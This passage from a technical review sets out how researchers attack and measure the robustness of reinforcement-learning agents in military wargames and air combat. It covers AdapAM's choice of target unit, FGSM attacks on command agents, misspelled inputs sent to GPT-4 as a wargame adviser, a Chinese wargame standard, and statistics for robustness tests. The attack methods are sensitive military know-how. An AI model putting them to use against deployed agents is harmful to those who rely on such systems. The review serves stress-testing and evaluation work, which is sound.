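When one side has many units, each unit often has its own network, which chooses actions based on what that unit can observe. An attacker who can alter only one unit's observations must choose which unit to mislead and what to make it do. Misleading a unit far from the fighting may not help the attacker, and the best target can change from moment to moment.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, describes AdapAM, an attack built around this choice. The group is based mostly at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AdapAM first selects a unit and the action it could take that would hurt the team most. It then looks for a small change to the unit's observation that makes the unit take that action. PA-AD, the "director" and "actor"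 attack on single agents, divides the work in a similar way.

One network picks a unit, and a second picks a harmful action for that unit. With a team of ten units and fifteen possible actions each, a single network would have to choose among 150 unit-action pairs, while the two networks choose among ten units and then fifteen actions. Both learn through soft actor-critic, with the team's reward reversed.

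The attacker cannot calculate gradients on the victims' networks, so AdapAM trains an imitation of each unit. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the imitation's actions from those of the real unit, and the imitation improves until the discriminator struggles to do so. AdapAM then uses the imitation's gradients to find the altered observation õ that minimises

‖õ − o‖ + max( max over a ≠ ã of Z(a | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 )

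where o is the true observation, ã is the harmful action, and Z is the score that the network gives an action before it converts scores into probabilities. If the best other action scores 4 and the harmful one scores 1, the second term is 3. It falls to zero once the harmful action has caught up, and from then on only the size of the change counts. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that works, whereas FGSM uses the whole of a fixed budget.

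Chen and colleagues call the setting "strict black-box" because the attacker never sees the victims' weights. But the attacker still needs to record the observations and actions of every unit, read the complete game state when it picks a target, and play against the victims repeatedly while it learns. A developer testing a team of agents would have all of this access, but an enemy in a wargame with hidden information would have none of it in full.

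The researchers tested AdapAM on four StarCraft battles, two football tasks and two navigation tasks. In the StarCraft battles, the victims were teams that normally beat the game's built-in opponent almost every time. The table shows how often they still won when the attacker intervened at every time step. The rival methods include a 2020 attack by Lin and others, which alters the observations of one fixed unit; AMI, which takes over the actions of one fixed unit; and MASafe, which alters the observations of all units.

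| Units in the team | No attack | AdapAM (one chosen unit) | Lin (one fixed unit) | AMI (control of one fixed unit) | MASafe (all units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 32% | 25% | 6% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 24 | 100% | 22% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| 27 | 94% | 28% | 47% | 39% | 23% |

Misleading a well-chosen unit did more damage than taking full control of a fixed one. On the largest map, AdapAM altered the observations of one of the 27 marines at each step, and the team's win rate fell by about two thirds. The team is probably vulnerable because its units depend on each other, so a unit that leaves its position at the wrong moment also exposes its neighbours. A tester who checks each unit separately, or always alters the same one, could therefore overestimate how robust a team is.

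On the two largest maps, MASafe did slightly more harm than AdapAM, but it altered every unit and made larger changes. On the 27-unit map its changes reached 0.39 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.19 for AdapAM. Chen and colleagues describe MASafe's changes as random. Random noise did little to the simulated robots in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the size of MASafe's changes may account for much of their effect. The results have no margins of error, so the gap of five or six percentage points between the two attacks is hard to interpret.

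Chen and colleagues also attacked teams trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes a team to a varied set of attackers. The training gave almost no protection. On the largest map, the ROMANCE team won 29% of its games under AdapAM, compared with 28% for the ordinary team, and without any attack its win rate was ten points lower than the ordinary team's. The paper's figures show that MASafe was a stronger attack than AdapAM on the two largest maps, although the researchers write that AdapAM was the strongest attack on the ROMANCE teams in all cases.

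They also measured how easily a defender could notice the attack, using a detector that predicts each unit's likely actions and flags unusual ones. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. On the largest map, the detector scored 0.36 against AdapAM, 0.62 against Lin's attack and 0.91 against MASafe.

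The contrast with MASafe is partly due to how F1 is calculated, assuming the detector judges each unit separately. A detector that catches 90% of altered units and wrongly flags 5% of the others has an F1 of about 0.95 if all 27 units are under attack, but about 0.56 if only one is, because of false alarms from the other 26. Lin's attack also alters a single unit, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.36 is better evidence that AdapAM is hard to detect.

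### One network for the whole force

A single network can also command every unit from one shared map. An attacker then doesn't need to choose which unit to target, because changing the map can misdirect the whole force. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, tested such an agent at Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They used the StarCraft II game engine with military symbols and scaled speeds, weapon ranges and damage to resemble real equipment.

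In the TigerClaw scenario, the agent commands a blue armoured force that must cross a dry riverbed with only two crossing points and defeat the defenders. In the second scenario, named after the US Army's National Training Center, blue defends a base against an attacking force. A script controls the red force in both. The agent earns 10 points for each red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each blue unit lost. In TigerClaw it also earns 10 for each unit that crosses the riverbed and loses 10 for each that retreats.

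The network receives a 256-by-256-pixel map image and 287 numbers, such as the type, health and position of units. It gives orders in turn to five groups: aircraft, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and tanks. Each group either does nothing or attacks towards one of nine sectors of the map. The researchers trained agents with PPO and with A3C, an older method in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel.

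Dabholkar and colleagues attacked the trained agents with FGSM, using full access to the network. They chose changes that made the agent's preferred order less likely. In most cases the median reward over 100 games fell steeply, even with an ε of 0.05 or 0.08. Larger changes added progressively less damage, and the researchers judged an ε of 0.1 the best compromise between damage and concealment.

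In TigerClaw, the attack sent blue units to sectors with no enemy, and some moved back and forth around one spot. Blue's aircraft, which are critical to winning the scenario, finished with about 2% of their health, while red's finished with 77%. In the defensive scenario, blue moved away from the advancing enemy instead of attacking it. As a result, blue's losses rose only slightly but red kept far more of its strength, so counting only blue's casualties would have missed most of the damage.

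Almost all the harm from small changes came from altering the map image. Altering only the 287 numbers barely reduced the reward, whereas altering only the image reduced it about as much as altering both, except for the poorly trained A3C agent in TigerClaw. The image's 65,536 pixels give an attacker far more inputs to change than the 287 numbers do. But an enemy who could adjust every pixel of a commander's map would already have broken into the command system, and could probably do worse things. The attack is a sound stress test of the network, but a few false reports of unit positions would be a more convincing example of what an enemy could do.

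The exception was the A3C agent in TigerClaw, which resisted the attack but scored much lower than the PPO agent when not under attack. To find out whether the algorithm or the quality of the training was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training a PPO agent after one million time steps instead of about 40 million. This agent scored and resisted the attack about as well as the A3C agent, which led them to suggest that better-trained agents are easier to attack.

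They explain this by arguing that the weaker networks are "flat". They drew 10,000 random points within ε of one observation and calculated how far the network's output moved from its original order. For the two weak agents, this change was almost always close to zero, so these agents gave practically the same order throughout the neighbourhood, with near certainty. On this account, partly trained agents resist noise because they respond little to detail in their observations, which would also explain their low scores.

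The evidence for robustness is weak. Testing random points reveals little about the worst case when an image has so many pixels. FGSM, which the researchers chose over PGD to save computing time, also works poorly on networks that give nearly all the probability to one action. The gradients it follows become tiny and may round to zero, even if a small change to the image would be harmful. The partly trained agent may therefore have withstood FGSM and still be easy to attack by other methods.

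Robustness scores can also make a weak agent look better than it is. Dabholkar and colleagues compared the algorithms by the share of normal reward that an agent keeps under attack. If a good agent falls from 100 points to 40 and a poor one from 30 to 28, the poor agent keeps 93% of its reward and the good one only 40%, even though the good agent still scores higher under attack.

The scenario itself can also expose an agent's weaknesses, even if the agent observes everything correctly and its opponent does nothing unusual. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, searches for such scenarios in Atlatl, a small wargame on a hexagonal grid. The method generates 20,000 varied scenarios, estimates which features affect the result most, and then makes small changes to a scenario to find versions in which an agent does badly. These changes reduced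 performance by up to 65%.

The thesis compares two scripted agents with a neural network trained on the test scenario. The scripts failed most when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed. The network was more sensitive to the length of the game and to terrain arrangements absent from its training. Changes near the centre of the map harmed performance most consistently. This weakness also matters outside the test, because an enemy can often choose where to fight, even though it usually cannot rearrange the terrain.

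### Language-model commanders

A language model can advise a wargame player or give orders itself, and it receives the situation as text and images. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming* (2024), Chen and Chu tested GPT-4 as an adviser in Command: Modern Operations, the software used in the 2022 experiment. Yuwei Chen had by then moved to the Aviation Industry Development Research Center of China, where Chu also works. They write that the research does not serve military purposes, although the scenario is an air strike on a command building.

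The researchers described the rules, the objective and the state of the blue aircraft to GPT-4, sent it screenshots during the game, and asked it what to do next. Players carried out its advice. In the normal game, GPT-4 suggested how to approach, when to launch and how to withdraw, and blue destroyed the target.

Chen and Chu tested robustness with four published tools that alter text, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which introduce misspellings. One of the two altered messages they show turned "the north" into "the N near", misspelled "next move" and added strings of nonsense characters. The other misspelled words such as "target" and "radar" and changed distances from nautical miles to millimetres and metres. GPT-4 interpreted both correctly and gave much the same advice as before.

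The paper draws contradictory conclusions from this. Chen and Chu write in the abstract that the experiments revealed language models to be susceptible to misleading inputs, but they claim "complete resilience" in the results section. Neither conclusion is well supported, because they tested one model in one scenario and report neither the number of altered messages nor a score for the quality of the advice. They acknowledge that other models might do worse. GPT-4 is also now old, so the result is a poor guide to whether current models are susceptible or resilient.

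The errors were also easy to notice. No air-defence missile has a range of a few millimetres, and GPT-4 could correct the figure from what it already knew about the Patriot system. Background knowledge would not help it correct a plausible error, such as a missile site reported 20 km from its true position. Such knowledge could also lead the model to replace a true figure with a false one if a scenario's designers had deliberately given a weapon an unusual range.

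Unlike the 2022 experiment, this one tested altered inputs on a model that makes decisions. But the alterations were mistakes like those people make when typing in a hurry. The tests did not include believable false reports, instructions hidden in the incoming text, or an opponent that learns to exploit the model's reactions.

### The 2025 standard for wargame systems

Chinese wargame developers now have a common specification for connecting such models. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, issued *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025), a voluntary group standard that took effect on 27 November 2025. The Institute of Automation, which developed AlphaWar, proposed the standard. The other drafters include Nankai University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and a test and training base of the PLA's National University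 of Defense Technology. The stated uses are defence education, emergency-rescue exercises and business games.

The standard does not require agents to be tested for robustness. It sets no limits on altered observations, no minimum score and no requirement for adversarial opponents. The closest provisions concern software faults. The program that runs an agent must catch errors in the agent's decision function and keep it working, and ensure the agent is stable and reliable during a game, but an agent that sends a disastrous order in the correct format would meet both requirements.

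Other provisions protect the game from cheating by requiring the system to check each player's identity and send red, blue and the umpires only the information meant for them. This makes it harder for an enemy agent to see the complete state, which AdapAM needs to choose its target. These provisions do not protect an agent that receives false information through its legitimate channel.

The prescribed interfaces would still make robustness tests simple to build. Every agent must provide a function that receives the current situation and returns a list of orders. A tester could add a program that alters the situation before the function receives it, or train an opponent against the unchanged agent. Developers can run games quickly on one computer without a network. They can also set the random seed, so an attacked game and a normal one could start with the same sequence of dice rolls, which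 would remove some of the luck from the comparison.

CICC's design standard also specifies how language models connect to the training environment. The environment supplies a written description of the situation and a simplified map image, and another function converts the model's written reply into orders with a unit, an action and a target. Altered text could therefore mislead the model, or its reply could be converted into the wrong orders, and the standard does not require testing for either problem. A robustness requirement would fit more naturally in T/CICC 31008-2025, a separate CICC standard that covers the algorithm models themselves and is one of the design standard's normative references.

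## How robustness is measured

Robustness has no agreed score. Researchers choose from several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

### Loss of return and loss of win rate

The most common measure is the difference between an agent's average return in normal conditions and under attack. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the exact form of this difference, the robustness gap:

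gap(s) = V(s) − Ṽ(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent observes the true state, and Ṽ(s) is the expected return when the most damaging permitted adversary chooses the agent's observations. In practice, testers estimate Ṽ(s) using the attacks available to them, so a weak attack makes the gap between V(s) and Ṽ(s) look smaller than it is.

Many papers divide the gap by the normal return to get a percentage. That percentage depends on where the designers put the zero of the reward scale. Suppose an agent's average return falls from 40 to 20, a loss of 50%. If the designers added 100 points to the return of every fight, the average would fall from 140 to 120, a loss of 14%, even though the agent flew exactly as before.

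An average return also combines wins, draws and losses into one number. In the simulation of Lv and colleagues, the reward is +50 for a kill, −50 for losing the aircraft and −20 for a draw. Ignoring discounting and smaller rewards, an agent that wins 70% of its fights and loses 30% has an average return of 20. An agent that wins 60%, draws 33% and loses 7% also has an average return of about 20. If an attack changed the second set of results into the first, the average return would be almost unchanged, but the agent would lose its aircraft more than four times as often.

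The drop in win rate, W₀ − W_ε, is easier to interpret. W₀ is the normal win rate and W_ε is the win rate under an attack with budget ε. This measure counts a draw the same as a defeat, so testers need to report defeats separately. It also depends on the opponent. An agent that always beats a weak script may fly much worse under attack and still win every fight. Its win rate would fall sooner against an evenly matched opponent.

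### Performance as the attack grows

A result at one ε is a poor predictor of the result at another. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the RADIAL training method and compared agents at several values of ε. The Pong agents faced a ten-step PGD attack on every frame, with an ε of 1, 3 or 5 grey levels out of 255. The agents for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, faced the MAD attack with an ε of 0.0375, 0.075 or 0.15. The table gives average scores. The "penalised" agents were trained with the SA-MDP penalty of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

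| Task and agent | No attack | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 |
| Pong, penalised DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| HalfCheetah, penalised PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |

Testing the Pong agents only up to three grey levels would have shown no difference between them, but at five, two of them lost nearly every point. The HalfCheetah curves cross, with the ordinary agent better at small errors and the penalised one better at large errors. Averaging each curve over the whole range gives the ordinary agent about 4,400 and the penalised one about 4,170, which hides the ordinary agent's collapse. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how large the errors will be in use. For an aircraft,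 that depends on how accurate its sensors are and what an enemy can do to them.

A curve's shape can also reveal a poor test. The worst-case return can never rise as ε grows, because a larger box contains every error in a smaller one. In CoinRun, a platform game, the RADIAL agent's average score rose from 7.12 without an attack to 7.34 at the largest ε. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that PGD is designed only to change the agent's actions, and the new actions are sometimes better. The rise is also about as large as its standard error, so it may be chance.

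A tester can instead look for the smallest damaging change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes attacks that do this for single decisions by searching for the nearest input that alters the network's output. For whole fights, the equivalent is the critical ε at which the win rate falls below a chosen level, such as 50%. This gives one number per agent, but it does not show whether the agent declines gradually or fails all at once.

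### Counting altered decisions

The budget ε limits the size of each change but not how many times the attacker may intervene. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also limited the number of interventions. In their formula, kₜ is 1 if the attacker alters the observation at time step t and 0 if not. The attacker looks for the changes δₜ that minimise

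Σₜ E[ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with aₜ drawn from π(sₜ + kₜδₜ) and Σₜ kₜ ≤ N

The smallest N that makes the agent fail is a measure of its robustness.

Sun and colleagues proposed two ways to choose when to attack an agent. In the critical point attack, the attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses the model to predict where every possible sequence of forced actions would lead a few steps later, and attacks only if an outcome is far enough from the normal one. In their example, a simulated car in the racing game TORCS, danger is measured by distance from the centre of the road. At step 36, no sequence was predicted to do enough damage, so the attacker waited. At step 64, one was predicted to take the car far off course by step 67. In the antagonist attack, the attacker uses only the agent's reward to train a network that decides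 when and how to intervene.

The critical point attack altered one decision in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout, and the antagonist attack altered fewer than five in four MuJoCo tasks. One earlier method had altered about a quarter of all steps, and another had altered about 120 observations per episode.

These counts leave out the size of each change, and the time they cover depends on how often the agent decides. Five altered decisions cover half a second at ten decisions per second, but five seconds at one per second. A car can leave the road after one wrong turn, whereas an aircraft in Kong and colleagues' dogfight must hold its advantage for five decision periods to win. A test of an air-combat agent should therefore report the total time under attack as well as the count.

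### The strongest attack found

A tester who tries several attacks usually reports the agent's worst result:

W_min = min( W₁, W₂, …, W_m )

Here Wᵢ is the win rate against attack i. The attacks may be altered observations or opponents trained against the agent. With trained opponents, the result gives a lower bound on exploitability. Nobody knows the strongest attack on a realistic agent, so W_min also depends on how hard the tester searched. It means little without the number of attacks and the amount of training used for each.

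Picking the lowest result also adds a bias in the other direction. Suppose a tester runs ten equally strong attacks, each over 100 fights, and the agent's true win rate is 70% against all of them. By chance alone, the lowest of the ten results would average about 63%. Rerunning the worst attack on new fights removes this bias.

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure that does not depend on any particular attack. They start from the worst-case reward:

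R_wc = min over all ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε of E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

Finding the worst change for each decision is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Their alternative uses interval bounds, the technique in Kong and colleagues' training penalty, to work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step.

For example, suppose an agent values attacking at 5, evading at 3 and searching at 1. If its observations can be off by up to ε, the bounds on these values are 4 to 6 for attacking, 1 to 4.5 for evading and 0 to 2 for searching. An attacker could therefore make the agent evade instead of attack, but could not make it search. The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) assumes that the attacker always causes the possible action with the lowest normal value, here evading, and adds up the rewards over the episode. Computing it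 takes one pass through the episode.

On RoadRunner, the penalised DQN agent scored 45,870 points normally and 44,300 under PGD with an ε of one grey level, but its GWC was zero. PGD may have missed a much more damaging attack, or the bounds may have allowed actions that no error of that size would cause, so the true worst-case score could be anywhere from zero to 44,300.

GWC can err in either direction, because the worst action now may not lead to the worst result later. Oikarinen and colleagues checked it against an exhaustive search on short stretches of Freeway. It matched the search at three values of ε. At two others it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the worst-case reward in the other three.

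Another measure is the action certification rate, the share of decisions that no error within ε can change. It can mislead because some changes of action are harmless. In Pong, with ε at one grey level, the rate was 100% for the penalised DQN agent and 89% for the RADIAL agent, but both had a perfect GWC. At five grey levels, only the RADIAL agent still won every point.

GWC needs a list of separate actions, so a tester could apply it to the choice Lv and colleagues' agent makes among five tactical commands, but not to its roll and pitch settings. Even the exhaustive search gives a guaranteed minimum only if both the agent and the simulator are deterministic, which rules out most wargames with dice.

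### Certified lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that an agent's performance stays above some level for every attack within a budget. The agent's true worst-case performance lies between this level and its performance under the strongest attack found.

*CROP* (2021), a framework for certifying policies, calculates a radius for each time step. The agent's action cannot change as long as the error stays below that radius. If ε is smaller than every radius in an episode, the agent acts exactly as it would without an attack, so in a simulator without randomness its return is also unchanged. Radii of 0.08, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.02 would guarantee the return only for an ε below 0.02, the smallest of the four. For larger values of ε, the method searches all the trajectories that an attacker could cause and takes the lowest return as the guarantee.

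Another approach handles randomness by smoothing the agent. The tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts on it. An attacker can then only shift the centre of the noise. If the shift is small compared with σ, most observations the agent receives under attack could also have arisen without the attack, so its fight results cannot change much.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review this line of work. One of the methods they describe, by Kumar and others (2021), handles attackers who adapt during the episode. For a result that is either a win or not, reasoning of this kind gives

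W_ε ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(W₀) − ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is the combined length of all the changes in the fight. If the smoothed agent normally wins 80% of its fights, the guaranteed win rate is 63% for an ε of half σ, 44% for an ε equal to σ, and 12% for an ε of twice σ.

In this formula, ε covers the entire fight, whereas a box limits the errors at each decision separately. Kong and colleagues allowed errors of 0.1 in each of 14 inputs. Changing every input by the full 0.1 gives a total change of length 0.1 × √14, or 0.37. With σ at 0.1, a change of that size at a single decision would reduce the guarantee from 80% to 0.2%. A larger σ would strengthen the guarantee, but the agent would have to fly on noisier observations, and its normal win rate would probably fall. The tester also has to estimate W₀ from a sample of fights, so the certificate holds only with a stated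 level of confidence.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average total reward instead of the chance of passing a threshold. Li, Panda and Xiang extend it to evaluators who dislike risk. They replace the average return with

(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ]

where R is the return and β is negative. For small β this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so erratic results lower the score. With β at −0.02, the two agents with an average return of 20 come apart. The one that loses 30% of its fights scores −3.5, and the one that loses 7% scores 5.1.

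Li, Panda and Xiang tested their method on OpenAI Gym tasks and on a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained only on average return, especially for large budgets. Beyond a certain point, more risk aversion lowered the bound because the agents became too cautious.

These certificates cover altered observations, and *Reward Certification* also considers altered actions. They do not cover an opponent that flies in an unfamiliar way.

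### One score for several indicators

Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations relying on a single measure such as average reward ignore signs of safety and stability. For example, an agent's average reward may hold steady while it collides more often. They also object that each study chooses its own test settings, which makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. Their paper, *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies*, appeared in the March 2026 issue of *Acta Electronica Sinica*, a Chinese electronics journal. The team works at Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, and includes He You, a radar and information-fusion specialist in the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

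Their Robustness Score measures how much several indicators fluctuate when the environment changes. It builds on the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation / mean

The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, which removes the units, so an evaluator can combine rewards, collisions and other quantities. Li, Ruan and colleagues use a version called the conditional coefficient of variation, or CondCV, to measure how much an agent's results fluctuate when its environment is perturbed. A lower value means a more stable agent.

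The Robustness Score weights its indicators by adapting α-Rank, a 2019 method for ranking strategies in games. α-Rank imagines a population whose members all use one strategy. Occasionally a member tries another, and the population is more likely to adopt it if it earns a higher payoff. α-Rank ranks strategies by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run, called the stationary distribution. The Robustness Score applies this method to a game based on how consistently the indicators rank the agents, and takes "objective" weights from the stationary distribution. It then mixes these with weights that experts set in advance.

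This scheme could give too little weight to the indicators that motivated it. Suppose reward ranks four agents A, B, C, D, win rate ranks them A, B, D, C, and a collision count ranks them D, C, B, A. Reward and win rate agree on five of the six pairs, while collisions disagree with reward on all six. If the scheme gives more weight to indicators that agree with each other, as the description suggests, collisions get the least, although they carry information that the other two lack. The experts' weights could restore the balance, but the result would then depend on their judgement.

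Li, Ruan and colleagues built competitive and cooperative test environments in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and ran several mainstream learning algorithms in them. They report that the score measures stability effectively under different settings, captures fluctuations in several indicators and works across tasks, but the abstract gives no figures to support this. They also suggest using the method when moving agents from simulation to real machines. Showing that a score reflects robustness would take an outside check, such as testing whether agents with high scores do better in environments not used to calculate the score.

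The coefficient of variation has weaknesses that any score based on it needs to correct. The table shows made-up results in five environments, with enough episodes in each that chance has little effect.

| Agent and indicator | Results in five environments | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, win rate (%) | 90, 80, 70, 85, 75 | 80 | 0.09 |
| Weak agent, win rate (%) | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.06 |
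| Careful agent, collisions | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Careless agent, collisions | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Agent with mixed rewards, return | 12, −8, 5, −6, 2 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Same agent with 100 points added | 112, 92, 105, 94, 102 | 101 | 0.07 |

The weak agent looks more stable than the strong one, although the strong agent's worst result is far better than the weak one's best. Even an agent that fails everywhere counts as perfectly consistent. For collisions, a careful agent with a single accident looks about 30 times less stable than an agent that collides ten times in every environment.

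The last two rows show what happens when the mean is near zero, which is quite possible in air combat because returns add up gains and penalties. The coefficient becomes very large, and it turns negative if the mean drops below zero. Adding a constant to the reward cuts the coefficient by a factor of 100 without changing the agent's behaviour. CondCV may include a correction, such as dividing by a fixed reference value, but the abstract mentions none. Publishing each indicator's mean and worst result next to the score would guard against most of these errors.

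Variation across environments is also weak evidence of how an agent would perform against a deliberate attacker. Suppose one agent wins 90% of its fights in 19 environments and 10% in the twentieth, while another wins 90% in half of the environments and 60% in the rest. Both have a coefficient of variation of 0.20, but an attacker who can choose the environment could reduce the first agent's win rate to 10% and the second's only to 60%. The score also covers only the changes the tester chose, which may not include false observations or an opponent trained to beat the agent. An evaluator could add such attacks as extra environments, but averaging would still dilute the effect of the worst ones.

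In *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Northwestern Polytechnical University combine indicators of a drone swarm, its environment and its success at the task, and analyse the swarm under different attack scenarios. They also train a model to estimate robustness from the indicators, and explain each estimate with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. This helps an engineer find which indicator lowered the score, but the estimate still depends on the attack scenarios they simulated.

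### How many fights a test needs

Chance affects every measure estimated from simulated fights. Suppose an agent wins 80 of 100 fights without an attack and 70 of 100 with one. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 87% for the first win rate and 60% to 78% for the second.

Comparing two intervals by eye is only a rough guide, so the tester should calculate an interval for the drop itself. The standard error of the difference is

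√( 0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100 ) ≈ 0.061

and 1.96 times this is about 12 points. The drop is therefore 10 points, give or take 12, and the data are compatible with no effect at all. If the true drop were 10 points, a test of this size would detect it little more than a third of the time.

The number of fights needed on each side follows from

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ W₀(1 − W₀) + W_ε(1 − W_ε) ] / (W₀ − W_ε)²

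The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the result is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 fights with the attack and another 290 without it.

| True win rate under attack (80% without it) | Fights needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,090 |
| 78% | about 6,500 |

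Kong and colleagues ran 1,000 fights per setting, which was ample to detect the fall in their unpenalised agent's win rate from about 80% to 40%. The difference between two strong attacks can be much smaller. On the 24-unit StarCraft map, the team won 22% of its games under AdapAM and 16% under MASafe. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 670 games for each attack.

These calculations matter most when a study finds no loss. If an agent wins 80 of 100 fights both with and without an attack, the measured drop is zero, with a margin of error of 11 points either way. The agent may be robust, or the attack may have lowered its win rate by 10 points. To support a claim that the loss is below five points, the upper end of the interval must be below five. With 1,000 fights under each condition and equal win rates of 80%, the margin shrinks to 3.5 points, which would be enough.

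Testers can get more information from the same number of fights by running them in pairs with the same starting positions and random seed, using the attack in only one fight of each pair. Only pairs with different results carry information about the attack's effect. If the attack turns 12 wins into defeats and 2 defeats into wins over 100 pairs, the win rate again drops by 10 points. A split at least that uneven would occur in only about 1.3% of tests if the attack made no difference. With 25 wins lost and 15 gained, the drop is the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

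Running more fights reduces uncertainty only about the trained network being tested. To show that one training method is more robust than another, researchers need to test several agents trained with each method, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did with at least 15.

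## Why decision models are harder to assess than image classifiers

Air-combat and wargame research lacks the kind of standard test that researchers use for image classifiers. They apply a standard set of attacks that change each picture in a fixed, labelled set by at most ε, then report a single number, the share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly. For example, RobustBench, a public benchmark, includes a model that labels 59.53% of pictures correctly under attack. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

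### What the classifier test assumes

A Chinese survey gives the definition behind this number. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, define a classifier's robustness as its accuracy in the worst case:

ρ = P( f(x + δ(x)) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier, and D the range of labelled pictures it should handle. The term δ(x) is the most damaging change to x within the limit ε. Most of the team work at the National University of Defense Technology, and their lead author is not the Sun behind the critical point attack. They reason that a small change does not alter what a picture shows, so the classifier's answer should not change.

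The formula requires a correct label, a fixed D, a meaningful ε and a single answer for each image. An agent in a simulated fight has no correct label for each action, and it creates its own D as it flies. It observes quantities with different units, which makes a single ε hard to interpret, and it takes hundreds of actions that affect one another.

### Actions without labels

*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) applies the criterion used for classifiers to agents that choose from a list of actions, so an adversarial attack succeeds if it changes the agent's action. Suppose an agent expects a return of 5.0 from locking its radar on to the opponent, 4.9 from attacking and 1.0 from disengaging. Switching from locking on to attacking lowers the expected return by 0.1, and switching to disengaging lowers it by 4.0, but the criterion counts each switch as one successful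 adversarial attack.

Many policies also choose partly at random. If a policy is equally likely to lock or attack in a given situation, its choice will differ half the time when the situation is repeated, even if its input has not been altered. For continuous controls such as roll and pitch, almost any change in the observation shifts the command slightly, so the tester has to decide how large a shift counts as a different decision.

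An attack can aim to increase an agent's reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that must respect safety limits. One of its comparison attacks uses false observations chosen to maximise the reward the agent expects, presumably because an agent pursuing more reward may cross those limits. Such an attack could look like an improvement by the usual measure, loss of return.

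A tester could measure how a changed action affects the chance of winning by replaying the fight from that point many times with the original action and many times with the changed one. If the change lowered the chance of winning from 80% to 70%, detecting the drop would take about 290 fights per action. Checking every decision in a 600-decision fight this way would take about 348,000 simulated fights. Most single decisions probably change the chance of winning by much less than ten percentage points, so they would need even more fights.

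### Errors that feed back into the fight

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast most neural networks, which make individual predictions with no continuity in time, with agents, which make sequences of decisions. An agent's wrong turn changes every situation that follows, while misclassifying one photograph has no effect on the next.

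Suppose an agent makes 600 decisions in a fight, and an error has a 1% chance of altering each one, independently of the others. Errors would alter six decisions per fight on average, and at least one in about 99.8% of fights (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰). An image classifier with the same error rate would label 99% of its pictures correctly.

The effect of the six altered decisions depends on which ones they are. If only five decisions are critical, such as when to turn away from a missile, random errors will miss all five in about 95% of fights, compared with about 37% if 100 decisions are critical. An attacker who can choose which six decisions to alter could hit all five critical ones every time. Pan and colleagues also observe that only some decisions in an episode are critical, and concentrate their attack on those.

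A simple model shows how errors can build up. Let dₜ be the distance between the aircraft's actual path and the path it would have flown without errors, and suppose each decision adds a small error e:

dₜ₊₁ = c·dₜ + e

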